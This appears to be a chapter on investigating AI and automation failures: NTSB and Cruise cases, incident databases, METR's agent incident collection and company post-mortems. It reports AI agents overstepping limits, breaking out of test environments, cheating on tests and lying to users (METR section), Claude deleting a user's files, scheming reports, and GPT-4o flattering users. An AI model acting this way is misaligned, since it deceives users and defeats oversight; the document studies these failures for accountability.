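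Companies that know the technology join an investigation as "parties". In Tempe these were Uber and Volvo, along with Arizona's transport department. Parties supply data and engineers and help to establish the facts, but board staff write the analysis. The people best able to explain Uber's logs worked for Uber, so investigators checked the logs against data from Volvo's separate recorders, and the two matched. The board can also issue subpoenas and expel a party. It expelled Tesla from another investigation in 2018, after the company released information about a fatal crash before the board had vetted it.

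The NTSB puts the facts in a public docket, separate from its conclusions. The docket for the Tempe crash includes the 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report* by the NTSB group that studied the driving system. Anyone who disagrees with the board's finding of probable cause can examine the same evidence.

The board cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. The transport department has to answer them within 90 days, but it doesn't have to agree. NHTSA (2020) replied to the Tempe recommendations after 86 days. Uber changed much more, and sooner. By December 2018, eleven months before the board adopted its report, Uber had switched the Volvo braking back on and restored the second employee. Uber had also gone through internal and external reviews and had been meeting the investigators, so it's hard to say how much the board's work contributed.

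The NTSB is small. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from a high of 445 the year before. It has requested $145 million for running costs and funding for 445 full-time posts. Its staff handle over 1,300 new domestic cases a year and assist with about 450 foreign ones. The highway office has 37 positions and about $11 million, and it chooses which crashes to examine. In the year to September 2025, it completed eight investigation reports, each between 18 and 25 months after the crash, and none concerned automated driving.

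Driving automation is a larger part of the board's work in 2026, which includes the Waymo collision with a child in Santa Monica and a fatal Tesla crash in Texas. After a Tesla crash, investigators usually have to determine whether the automation was on, which was not in question in Tempe. The vehicle's recorded data is often the best evidence.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi ran her over, stopped, then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Several inquiries then examined how the taxi had behaved and what Cruise had told the authorities.

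Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to explain what the car did and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator, with parts of the engineering report blacked out.

Exponent found that the car dragged the woman because its software misidentified which part of the car had hit her. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used to locate the collision detected only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of a map error. The car set off again almost as soon as it had stopped, reached 7.7 mph, and stopped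 for good only after a mismatch in its wheel speeds registered as a fault. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout.

Exponent judged that an attentive human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her, but would have realised that something had happened and would not have driven on. Exponent declined to name a single root cause for the whole incident. It found that the root cause of the second movement was that the system mistook the collision for a side impact, and that the map error contributed.

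Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Staff at the main briefings did not mention the dragging and expected officials to see it in a full video, which they played or tried to play. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established intent to mislead.

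A law firm working for the company has no power to compel witnesses, and some employees Cruise had laid off declined to talk. Quinn Emanuel also did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, but its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length and contains nothing about those at General Motors.

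In November 2024 Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Its written report the day after the crash left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct this in another report nine days later. It agreed to pay $500,000 and meet conditions for three years in return for a deferred prosecution. The admission doesn't strictly contradict Quinn Emanuel's January report, because companies settle for many reasons and an intent to influence an inquiry is easier to prove than an intent to deceive. But anyone who read only that report would have had a milder picture. The private inquiry did help the public one, since prosecutors gave Cruise credit for the internal investigation and for publishing it.

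A standing order requires companies to report such crashes to NHTSA, but Cruise's report was incomplete. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching a video it had requested, and separately fined Cruise $1.5 million. An investigator who accepts a company's summary without the raw recordings can miss the most important fact in the case.

Regulators can also act in ways the NTSB can't. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, and in November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. But the public learned less from NHTSA's defect investigation. The detailed explanation of the dragging came from the consultants Cruise had paid. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased business operations, and its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), is two pages long.

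### Proposals for an AI accident board

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. The Tempe investigation makes it fairly clear which of the NTSB's features are worth copying: it can demand evidence, its purpose is not to assign blame, it is independent of the regulator, and it publishes the facts.

An AI board would also need the access to models and training data that METR wants for outside researchers, and the power to order companies to preserve their logs within days.

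The United States tried something similar for cybersecurity in 2021, when President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, inspired by the NTSB. In 2024 the board found that hackers linked to China had got into Microsoft's email service through a series of avoidable security failures. But it had no subpoena power, and its members held other jobs in government or industry. The Trump administration dismissed them all in January 2025, while they were investigating another major intrusion. An AI board created by executive order would be just as easy to close.

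Two prominent American proposals from 2025 address related problems, but neither would create a body to investigate AI failures and publish the causes. The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July, called for more federal capacity to respond to AI incidents and a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to put advanced models through a government testing programme before release. Britain has legislated for investigations in one sector, through the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for inspectors who will investigate self-driving incidents without assigning blame.

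### The case against a board

Aircraft have certified designs and airworthiness rules to measure a failure against, while AI has no shared technical standard. This makes it harder to call an AI system defective, but the NTSB still found out what had happened in the 2018 Uber case, when there was no federal performance standard for automated driving. It compared the car's behaviour with Uber's own design and judged the company's management by principles borrowed from aviation.

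Trade secrets are a more serious problem. The published Exponent report is missing whole passages on how Cruise's software perceived the road and planned its movements. Readers can still follow why the car dragged the woman, but they can't check whether the wider design made that kind of mistake likely. With a language model, the equivalent secret would be the training data, which may contain the explanation for the failure. An investigator could examine it on the company's premises, as Exponent did with Cruise's recordings over several days, and publish only the findings. That protects the company reasonably well, but the public has to trust the investigator.

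Few AI accidents are similar enough to compare. The Tempe crash was the first known pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, and investigators could still explain it because the recordings were so complete, but they could not have said how often the same flaw caused trouble elsewhere. NHTSA looked more widely after the Cruise crash, analysing 2,759 reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision. A board for chatbots and agents, by contrast, would probably receive far more complaints than it could investigate and would have to choose a few cases, as the NTSB's highway office does.

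The best argument against a separate board is that regulators already cover many of the places where AI does harm. When a hospital's diagnostic tool fails, the investigators need to understand medicine and hospitals, and a medical regulator starts with more of that knowledge. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because the same model may run in a hospital, a bank and a coding tool. Three regulators would each have to learn how to examine the model, or else investigate without examining it. The NTSB handles a similar problem with a research and engineering office of 49 positions, whose staff support investigators in different kinds of transport and worked on the Tempe case. A shared technical team that lent experts to existing regulators would meet much of the need, but it would not cover failures that belong to no sector, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's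 computers.

The length of investigations would be a problem under any of these arrangements. The Tempe investigation took 20 months, and an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes a case, and an AI investigator would have to do so routinely.

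## Databases of incidents and what can be learned from them

The NTSB finishes only a handful of road-crash investigations a year, while the OECD's monitor of AI incidents grew by about 600 records in the three weeks to 2 December 2026. Most of those records are a paragraph or two drawn from the news. Engineers can search them for earlier failures like the one they are dealing with, and researchers can look for patterns across thousands of events. How far to trust those patterns depends on how people and software made the records.

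### How four collections gather their records

Members of the public submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each report describes a new incident or one already in the database. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a leaderboard encourages people to submit more.

An incident can take weeks to appear in a database. The broadcaster ABC published the story of Rebecca Green, the Australian patient with the false drug claim in her medical record, on 14 August 2026. The AI Incident Database listed it five weeks later, on 18 September, as report 7975, attached to Incident 1695. The editors put "reportedly" in the title because they had a news story and not the recording of the appointment. The newest incident that month was number 1697. The numbering has since passed 1,780, according to the database's *Chatbot developers* page.

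The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers an event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. In practice, all four collections depend on failures becoming public, because none has routine access to those that companies keep to themselves.

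The OECD's monitor has no submission queue yet and runs on software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI.
2. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
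3. The models repeat the exercise on each article, and the group takes whichever label most of its articles received.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and a set of labels from three of the articles, chosen by the standing of the outlets.
5. Software compares the new summary with existing ones and picks the ten most similar. A model then decides whether any of them describes the same event.

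The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 incidents and hazards on 2 December 2026. The OECD's description gives two figures for how many the monitor adds each day, about 10 and about 30. The monitor's recent growth fits the higher figure.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label reports from the AI Incident Database and collects no events of its own. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tool as a proof of concept, and by November 2026 it covered 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Because the tracker and the database use the same reports, finding a trend in both is not independent confirmation of it.

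### From a news story to a coded record

In November 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic's Claude had deleted a year's worth of lecture notes and a syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude had given it a routine editing task. The files turned out to be recoverable.

The OECD's monitor has a record of the event, dated 9 November. If the software followed the published method, it grouped the articles, classified the event as an incident, found no earlier record of it and then filled in the labels. These list the industry as education and training, the people affected as "consumers", the type of harm as economic or property, and the system's tasks as chatbot interaction and content generation. The record also includes a short AI-written argument that the harm was real "even though recovery was possible".

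Some of these labels are doubtful. Baude was preparing his teaching, so "workers", which the monitor uses elsewhere, would fit at least as well as "consumers". The autonomy label matters more. The record lists "low-action autonomy (human-in-the-loop)", which suggests a person approved what Claude did, but nothing in the summary indicates that Baude approved the deletion. The remedy would be a clearer warning if he clicked "yes" without reading, or a permission check if Claude deleted the files without asking.

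The record also leaves out most of what an investigator would need: Baude's instructions, the version of Claude, the tool it used and the permissions he had given it. Ezell and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing reporting processes did not capture enough to explain incidents involving agents. This record supports that conclusion, though it has enough detail for someone to find the case and count it.

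### Sorting by cause and sorting by harm

The AI Incident Database hosts taxonomies of cause and taxonomies of harm.

The main taxonomy of causes is Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor devised. A coder records what the system was meant to do, what technology it used and what technical fault produced the failure. Each label is either "known" or "potential", so a coder can enter a suspicion without presenting it as a finding. MIT's causal taxonomy is much coarser. It classifies incidents by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

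The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. One of MIT's two taxonomies has seven domains, such as "discrimination and toxicity", divided into 24 subdomains.

One reasonable coding of Baude's lost notes under all four looks like this:

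| Taxonomy | Coding | Where another coder might differ |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: editing documents (known). Technology: language model (known). Failure: misread instruction (potential) | The fault may lie in the software that let Claude handle files |
| MIT causal | AI, unintentional, after deployment | A human caused it, by giving Claude too much access |
| CSET | Tangible harm to property, occurred | The files came back, so there was no lasting loss |
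| MIT domains | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Little room for doubt |

The least ambiguous rows are the least useful for preventing similar incidents. Under MIT's causal taxonomy, Baude's notes, Lemkin's database and the false entry in Green's medical record could all get the same three labels, even though their fixes would have little in common. GMF is more specific, but a list of technologies becomes outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list written before the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. If editors keep revising the list, they can no longer compare one year with the next.

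Sidhu and colleagues class MIT's domains as a taxonomy of harm, but the domains mix types of harm with sources of harm. "Malicious actors" and "AI system safety, failures and limitations", for example, are sources. A pensioner who loses money to a cloned-voice scam suffers much the same harm as one who loses it to a faulty banking chatbot, but the two incidents fall into different domains.

Editors have not applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed its approximately 750 incidents in 2024, 214 had CSET labels. They found that editors can't avoid uncertainty about an incident's cause, the extent and severity of its harm, and the technical details of the system. They recommend recording that uncertainty, as GMF's "potential" label does. Some harms are hard to record as incidents under any taxonomy because they are serious only when many minor cases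 are added together. For example, a hiring tool that slightly marks down one group of applicants may never produce a case that a newspaper would report.

### How often coders agree

The best available measurement of agreement between coders is a small one. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled the same ten incidents, using only the reports in the AI Incident Database. For ordered scales the initiative measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

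κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two ratings) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, so their squared disagreements were 69% as large as chance would produce. Their agreement on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act scored 0.56.

The severity figure may understate how well the reviewers agreed. Each reviewer rated ten types of harm for every incident, and most incidents cause no harm of most types. When both reviewers give the lowest rating nearly every time, little disagreement is expected by chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Both scores are also very imprecise because they are based on ten incidents.

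The two reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on agreed labels, and the initiative tested eight language models against those. Several matched or beat the "human baseline" on severity, domain and cause. This baseline is easier to beat than it sounds, because it measures how well the reviewers agreed with each other, while the models were compared with the agreed labels. Suppose one reviewer rates an incident 2, the other rates it 4, and they settle on 3. The squared gap between the reviewers is 4, but the squared gap between each reviewer and the agreed label is only 1, so a model exactly as erratic as either reviewer would appear to beat them both.

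Four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers on the EU risk levels less than chance would predict. After the initiative rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the baseline on all five sets of labels. But the initiative tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final score. It plans a larger study and will set some incidents aside as a check.

The tracker's noisy labels can still show the direction of a trend if a model mislabels incidents from 2021 and 2025 in the same way. Statements about a single incident's severity are much less reliable.

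### Inferring causes from news reports

Outsiders seldom know why an AI system failed, but Pittaras and McGregor (2023) argue in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that experts can still narrow the possibilities. ("Open source" here means publicly reported.) News reports nearly always reveal what the system was for, and often what kind of technology it used. An expert who knows how that technology tends to fail can then list likely technical causes and mark them "potential".

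The Tempe crash gives a rough idea of how well this would work. A self-driving car hit a woman crossing a dark road. Its sensors had detected her in time, but its software was discarding her earlier positions. From a report of the crash, an expert might well have listed poor detection at night as a potential cause, and it's hard to see how anyone outside could have inferred the software problem. An expert could more easily have guessed, correctly, that the operator was distracted. Expert inference is probably better at finding the familiar causes of a failure than the unusual ones.

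In 2024, Simon Mylius, who built the classifier behind MIT's tracker, tried a more automated approach, using language models to draft fault trees of possible causes from incident reports. A model can do this for a thousand incidents in the time an expert needs for a few. But it works from the same news story as the expert, and it can propose plausible causes that the story contains no evidence for. These drafts are sensible checklists for someone about to request logs. If nobody requests the logs, the causes remain guesses, and counting them across a thousand incidents would mostly measure which causes the model tends to propose.

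### Studies of the whole collection

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) accepts the criticism that a collection built from news stories is a poor source of technical lessons. It argues that such a collection is a good source on what people do after harm occurs, because newspapers cover apologies, lawsuits and product withdrawals. The paper analyses 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database, and finds that having an identifiable culprit did not reliably lead to accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built the system, who was harmed and how badly. Because the evidence comes from news stories, a company that quietly compensates a victim would look the same as one that did nothing.

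*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers list with a catalogue of risks from academic research and with the harms reported in the AI Incident Database. The developers' list contains about 3,000 distinct risks, extracted from almost 460,000 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face. Model cards are the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, while researchers wrote more about effects on society. Neither group paid much attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among real incidents.

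That gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Many models on Hugging Face are small or experimental, and their makers have little reason to discuss fraud. Fraud is common in the incident database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database's editors added 148 incidents in the three months to July 2026, and that the largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27.

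According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents. An earlier version of the tracker, *AI Incident Tracker*, classed 51% of incidents as intentional.

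Incident databases include many cases of deliberate misuse, which is a serious limitation for anyone studying how AI systems fail. When a criminal clones a daughter's voice to extort money from her father, the voice generator has done what its user wanted. Such cases matter for policing and product safeguards, but they contain no malfunction to explain. They also make trends harder to interpret. The falling share of capability failures doesn't show that those failures became rarer, since a large enough increase in deepfakes would shrink their share even if their number had doubled.

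Work published in 2026 has mostly tracked changes in media attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's records of media-reported incidents and hazards into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. It finds that some themes take a growing share of coverage, some take a shrinking share, and others rise and fall.

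Another group of researchers searched online posts, rather than press reports, for signs of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues something its developers or users did not intend. Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that 183,420 posts passed a first screening and 698 distinct incidents remained after further filtering. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319 over six months. Online posts are a useful addition because users see things that journalists never hear about. But the filtering consisted of screening by a language model, more detailed scoring and the removal of duplicates. A post can pass these steps without anyone having seen the agent's logs, and users can't easily tell a scheming agent from a confused one. The monthly number may also have risen partly because more people started using agents and posting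 about them.

### Why a count is not a rate

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the security blog RockCyber, which took the figures from the AI Index, an annual statistical report. That is a rise of 55%. It's tempting to conclude that AI became more dangerous, but the count is the product of several numbers:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported × share of reports recorded

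If people used AI three times as much and each use became half as likely to cause harm, the number of recorded incidents would rise by 50%, all else being equal. The same rise could occur with no change in use or risk if newspapers reported 50% more of the harms. Only the total is public, and nobody knows what share of harms gets reported.

The last factor, the share of reports that editors record, can vary a lot. After seeing stories about manipulated video in Kosovo's elections, Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and shouldn't be taken to measure how often harm occurs. The search was worth doing because the foreign press had largely ignored those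 cases. It also suggests that similar searches in other small countries might find many more incidents.

Editors also keep adding old events. In September 2026 they added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022 for using a licence-plate reader to follow his estranged wife. Additions like this change the totals for earlier years, so Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that its published figures may not match the latest ones. The most recent year is always the least complete, so a chart can understate a rise or show a fall that later disappears.

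What counts as an incident can also change. The AI Incident Database's rules for accepting reports grow as new kinds of cases arrive. This is sensible for a changing technology, but an event the editors left out in 2020 might qualify in 2026.

The OECD's monitor has a different problem with duplicates. It adds articles to an existing event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. News of a lawsuit, a verdict or an official inquiry nearly always comes later than that, so serious, well-investigated failures are the most likely to be counted several times. In November 2026, for instance, Australia's prime minister announced a new AI regulator after an OpenAI agent had breached a health department website in June. The monitor recorded the announcement as an incident dated 10 November, on the grounds that the breach had caused harm.

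The software can also merge unrelated events. One record dated 1 December 2026 combines a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, with a real attack on Canadian government systems, which also has its own record with the same date. The explanation accompanying the combined record treats the breach of the simulated network as actual harm.

The hazard category is even looser. Six of the first 17 records that the OECD listed for that day were hazards, including a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices, a credit-rating agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. A total that counts these together with deaths and data breaches is hard to interpret.

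The OECD tries to correct for press attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all news events about AI. In a 2026 conference talk, it reported that incidents were rising while this ratio stayed stable, and the monitor's front page now describes the ratio as having fallen. The correction helps a little because it removes growth that comes purely from more AI news. But a month full of stories about AI share prices would lower the ratio even if AI systems were no safer.

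Statisticians sometimes estimate how many events two lists have both missed from how much the lists overlap. If one database held 400 incidents from a year, another held 300, and 100 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 400 × 300 / 100 = 1,200. The method assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make an event more likely to appear in the other. Incident databases don't meet that assumption because they draw on the same newspapers, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too small. Failures that no one outside the company noticed can't appear in either list.

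A count of incidents can establish only a minimum. If the database holds a dozen well-sourced cases of lawyers filing invented citations, this has happened at least a dozen times, and a law firm can act on that without knowing the rate.

### METR's 44 agent incidents

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The report's collection of agents acting against their users' intentions might seem to be the inside view that the public databases lack, but most of it did not come from the companies' private files. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the sources of the 44 cases:

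| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the models' capabilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies, in private and anonymously | 2 |

METR scored every incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was allowed to do, for example by breaking out of a restricted test environment. Deception covers the steps it took to hide this, such as lying to the user. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents came from that model's system card, so it was probably grading its own behaviour in some cases.

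METR has the transcripts of its own tests, which are far better evidence than a news story. An incident could qualify even if no one outside was harmed or noticed it. Where METR relied on a company's published description, it often had very little detail, and it warns that this makes grading harder.

The collection is as selective as any press database. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating, and included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. For the public cases, an AI agent searched company documents for incidents described in enough detail. Half of the final collection comes from Anthropic's system cards. That share mainly reflects how fully Anthropic describes its models' misbehaviour, and treating it as evidence that they misbehave most would penalise the company for publishing.

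In 25 of METR's 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. METR chose cases for their interest, so this share doesn't estimate how often overreach comes with deception. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. However, an agent that had erased its traces would have been much less likely to make the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch.

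METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which draws on more than the collection, concludes more broadly that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

Companies could miss incidents even with good intentions. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

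Fear of liability also discourages companies from documenting the incidents they catch. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to contribute their own records, but that eight years later they have not done so as he had hoped. He notes that many companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

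## Companies' published accounts of their own failures

Some companies publish post-mortems on their own websites. Unlike newspapers, they can consult the logs, the training methods and the employees who made the decisions. But they also choose what to leave out, and outsiders usually can't check. The accounts below cover failures ranging from a chatbot that flattered its users to agents that applied for American visas.

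### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first account of the failure. OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday as a stopgap, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

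The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised that first account as "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, which reminded him of a good post-mortem of a service outage.

The second account explains how the flattery probably arose. During reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that scores well, OpenAI rates each of the model's replies on several measures. The April update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

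An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main measure counts for 80% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery even though nobody decided it should.

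OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published little evidence for it. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would show how much they contributed, but OpenAI reported no such test. It also gave no figures for the weights or for how much more sycophantic the model had become.

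Outsiders had even less evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday to reduce the flattery, so some of those differences may have been part of the fix.

OpenAI explains more convincingly why its release checks failed. The new version generally did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the expert staff who talk to each new model before release thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The thumbs ratings and the A/B test both measure whether people like the replies, so the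 A/B test was unlikely to catch a model that training had made too eager to please.

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI admitted that releasing the update was "the wrong call", but did not say who made the decision or whether a deadline influenced it. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even small changes. OpenAI had not yet done most of this when it published the account.

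### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining that its answers had got worse. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models, not to faults in the models themselves.

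| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Fix deployed 4 September, on most platforms by 16 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rolled back 4 September on one model and 12 September on another |

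The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

A fault that affects a small share of requests can reach a large share of users. If it affects 0.8% of requests, and requests are independent, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of encountering it at least once. In this case the requests weren't independent, because the system tended to keep sending a user to the same server. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

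The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word and engineers added a workaround. (A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip.) The following August they identified what they believed was the root cause. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could give different answers for which word was most likely. The engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely words could also return completely wrong results, and the workaround had been hiding this. After finding one cause, the engineers had removed a protection they still needed, which is what critics of the term "root cause" worry about.

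Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic admitted that its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to find. The company ended up relying on users' complaints. Yan and colleagues, in the 2025 study of cloud services mentioned earlier, likewise found that people had reported more than a third of a large provider's incidents. Automated monitoring detects outages but misses slight declines in the quality of answers.

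Anthropic published some of the code involved, an internal message that demonstrated the compiler bug, and the share of traffic affected on each platform. An outside engineer can follow the reasoning from this, but only Anthropic can check the percentages. The company also built tests that distinguish working versions of the software from broken ones. Its status page entry for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), declared the matter resolved on 17 September, while the routing fix was still being rolled out to Amazon's cloud platform.

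Anthropic also says in the post-mortem that it never lowers Claude's quality because of demand or server load. The bugs alone can explain the complaints, but outsiders cannot rule out such a practice from the published account.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

Thai characters in an English sentence are easy to spot. When a safety filter stops working, users see nothing unusual.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had failed to screen some chats for help with biological weapons. The chats were between its models and contractors, whose feedback the company collects. A classifier, a program that labels text as dangerous or safe, should have screened them but did not run on them from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people took part in the chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap.

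Anthropic traced the gap to a configuration setting meant for internal testing. The setting stopped the classifier from blocking conversations and, by mistake, from recording which ones it classified as dangerous. Because one setting controlled both protections, a single mistake was enough to disable them.

An empty log can also mean either that the contractors are asking harmless questions or that the filter is off. A weekly test message that should trigger the classifier would probably have exposed the gap within days.

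Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations the company had kept. Staff then read 62 flagged conversations that had not come from deliberate safety testing, and found no case where misuse had produced practical help. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is plausible, but staff read fewer than one conversation in two million, so the conclusion depends heavily on how many dangerous ones the scan missed.

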